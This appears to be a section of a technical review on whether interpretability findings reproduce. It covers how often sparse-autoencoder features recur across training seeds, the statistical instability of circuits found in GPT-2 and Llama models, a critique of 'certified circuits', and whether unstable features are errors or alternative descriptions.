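Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the same layer of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap is still far greater than chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 to a given feature.

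Some of the features that didn't recur were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. Its partner under the other seed had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

### Features that vary inside a space that recurs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature, they calculated the share of other runs that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% recurred in at most 5% of runs.

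The unstable features were active less often, and removing four times as many of them as stable features did less damage to the rebuilt activations and the model's next-word predictions. Their descriptions were more often about spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable features more often responded to phrases such as "no longer".

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs span nearly the same subspace. Suppose one run produces the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another produces (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Either set can describe every point in three-dimensional space if negative amounts are allowed. But no cosine between the sets exceeds 0.67, so comparing features individually would show no close matches.

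The subspace result should also be compared with what a random subspace would achieve. The unstable features effectively fill 59% to 65% of the dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variation in any set of directions. The stronger evidence is that one run's subspace described a second run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own subspace did.

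In a control experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable, yet some had descriptions that predicted their activity well. A description that predicts a feature's activity well is therefore weak evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned.

### Making features recur

The type of SAE makes a large difference in these results for GPT-2 with about 60 active features. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

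| SAE type | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Training on more data makes SAE features more consistent, up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). In one setup, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, although the smallest SAE already rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the reference. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that features would recur. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even with 10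 billion tokens.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. Among surviving features, the share that recurred across seeds under the strict criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the setting they studied most closely, only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, so the number of shared features rose much less sharply, from at most 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by reducing the dictionary to a better size, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size to check. Paulo and Belrose had also found a share of 42% on a larger Pythia model without any penalty, so the improvement may mostly reflect an unusually unstable baseline.

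They also tested steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but the 13.0% figure leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid description. Counting those as failures lowers it to 8.0%.

Pooling several runs looks more promising. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the ones that recurred most. After brief further training, it had fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations about as well. However, this method requires training several SAEs first.

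### Circuits as statistical estimates

A common test task for circuits uses sentences in which, for example, Jessica and Rachel go to the garden and Rachel gives a drink to someone. The model should predict "Jessica". To find out whether a connection $e$ between two components matters, researchers run the model on this sentence $x$, but replace the signal $M_e$ on that connection with its value from a corrupted sentence $x_{\text{corr}}$ with different names. The connection's score is the change in the model's preference for the right answer:

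$$S(e) = Y\bigl(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\bigr) - Y\bigl(x, M_e(x)\bigr).$$

They average the scores over many sentences and keep the connections with the largest effects.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that this average is an estimate from a sample and should be reported with its uncertainty. In GPT-2, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across sentences was typically about half the mean. With a faster gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

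They then drew 100 new datasets from each original by sampling with replacement (the bootstrap), and used each one to find a circuit. The average Jaccard similarity between circuits was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that similarity share about 72% of their connections. The table shows the similarity for each task and, in brackets, how often the circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

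| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Singular or plural verb | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| A later year than the one given | – | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

On two of the tasks, the Llama circuits differed from the model on most inputs. They were poor explanations, so their instability is weak evidence about good circuits. The results on the years task are more worrying because those circuits matched the model 79% of the time and still varied widely.

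Circuits were more alike when Méloux and colleagues generated fresh datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80) than when they resampled the data. This is odd because resampling a dataset should not normally cause more variation than replacing it. For Llama on the first task, the error was 66% with resampled data and 15% with fresh data, so the experiments may have differed in some other way.

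The method's settings also mattered. On the task with years, changing one setting produced a circuit whose similarity to the reference circuit was only 0.09, although the two had similar errors (20% and 19%). This is the Rashomon effect again, with several explanations of one model instead of several models. When the researchers varied many choices at once for GPT-2, the 330 resulting circuits together used 464 of the 32,491 possible connections, and only four connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits (a figure caption gives seven).

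Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average similarity under the bootstrap is above 0.8. This is strict for small circuits, because replacing one connection out of seven lowers the similarity to 0.75.

### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes resampling part of the method. The researchers might start with 50 photographs of crocodiles, delete each one with a probability of 60%, and find a circuit from those that remain. They repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears. With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.95, they keep a component if its probability of selection is above 95%, drop it if the probability is below 5%, and otherwise label it undecided and also leave it out of the circuit.

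As with the certificates for attributions, the guarantee covers every change up to a certain size. Here the size is the number of examples that someone adds, removes or replaces:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor,$$

where $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deletion. For the photographs, $r$ is 1. If someone replaces one photograph, the deletion step removes the replacement in 60% of runs, so it can affect at most 40% of them. A component with more than 95% of the runs therefore keeps more than 55%. Two replacements could affect 64% of runs, and the majority might disappear.

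This argument proves that most runs would still select the component, but not the theorem's stronger conclusion that the component would remain certified. Certification requires selection in 95% of runs. A component selected in 95.1% of runs could fall to 94% after one replacement and become undecided.

Anani and colleagues report guarantees for GPT-2 against as many as 59 changes to a dataset of 100 prompts. These guarantees use a deletion probability of 99%, which leaves an average of one prompt per run and none in about 37% of runs. A component can then reach the threshold only if the method also selects it in most of the empty runs, unless the software redraws those samples, which would change the distribution that the proof assumes. A circuit made of such components barely depends on the data, so it is easy to certify against changes to the dataset.

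Anani and colleagues also ran the whole procedure 40 times on 100 classes of photographs, changing only the seed for the random deletions. The circuits had an average overlap (IoU) of 0.973, which they describe as "stable by construction". With 1,000 deletions per run, the standard error of a component's share is about 0.7 percentage points near the 95% threshold, so only components very close to the threshold can change status. A plain majority vote over 1,000 runs should be similarly repeatable. The original method, which picks the highest-scoring components from all the photographs, has no random step, so its overlap should be 1.

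The 0.973 therefore means that 1,000 deletions are enough to average out most of the noise the procedure introduces. It doesn't address Méloux and colleagues' concern, which was about circuits found from different data. A more relevant test compared circuits found from ordinary photographs with circuits found from unusual photographs, such as those of objects in unfamiliar settings. Certified circuits usually overlapped more than uncertified ones, although Anani and colleagues made the comparison at the circuit size where certified circuits had their largest accuracy advantage.

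The accuracy results for the certified circuits also raise a question about faithfulness. On photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full network was right 7% of the time and the circuits 94%. A circuit that is right where the network is wrong doesn't describe what the network does. The test also uses only photographs of each circuit's own class, so a circuit that labeled every photograph "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

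### Errors or alternative descriptions

When a feature or circuit doesn't recur, the method may have made a mistake, or the network may have several equally good descriptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple descriptions of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "either but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

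One study found 85 circuits that reproduced a network's answers perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 ways to read each circuit as a series of logical steps. Sampling noise can't explain this, because the study enumerated the circuits instead of estimating them. The count treats circuits that differ by a single connection as separate, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer valid descriptions. Still, the result shows that reproducing a network's answers isn't enough to single out one circuit.

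Features have a similar problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on part of the data will eventually find the same features as one trained on all of it, but their proof assumes, among other things, that the best set of features is unique. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an older technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, that guarantees a unique answer if each feature appears nearly alone in some example. Nobody knows whether a language model's features meet that condition, and the classical version of the technique can't handle negative activations.

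Gerasimov and colleagues favour the view that unstable features are often different descriptions of the same space. They support it with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lie in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. This shows that the explanation is possible. However, the researchers had used 20 specific features in that plane to build the data, and the SAEs mostly missed them. An unstable feature can therefore help rebuild the activations without matching the features that produced them.

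If features that fail to recur are errors, researchers should train several SAEs and trust only the features that keep appearing. If they are alternative descriptions, a feature found once may be as legitimate as any other, but nobody should call it the model's own unit of reasoning or call a subset of components "the" circuit for a task. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the model.

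A bank can often work with that weaker standard. Suppose the bank finds a feature for low savings, and the model approves Alice's loan once that feature is suppressed. The intervention changed the decision, whether or not a run with another random seed would have found the same feature. This doesn't prove that the model treats savings as a separate concept.

Claims that something is absent are much harder to support on either view. If the bank searches one SAE for a feature that represents Alice's postcode and finds none, an SAE trained with another seed might still have one. The bank should search several SAEs and also change the postcode on her application to see whether the decision changes.
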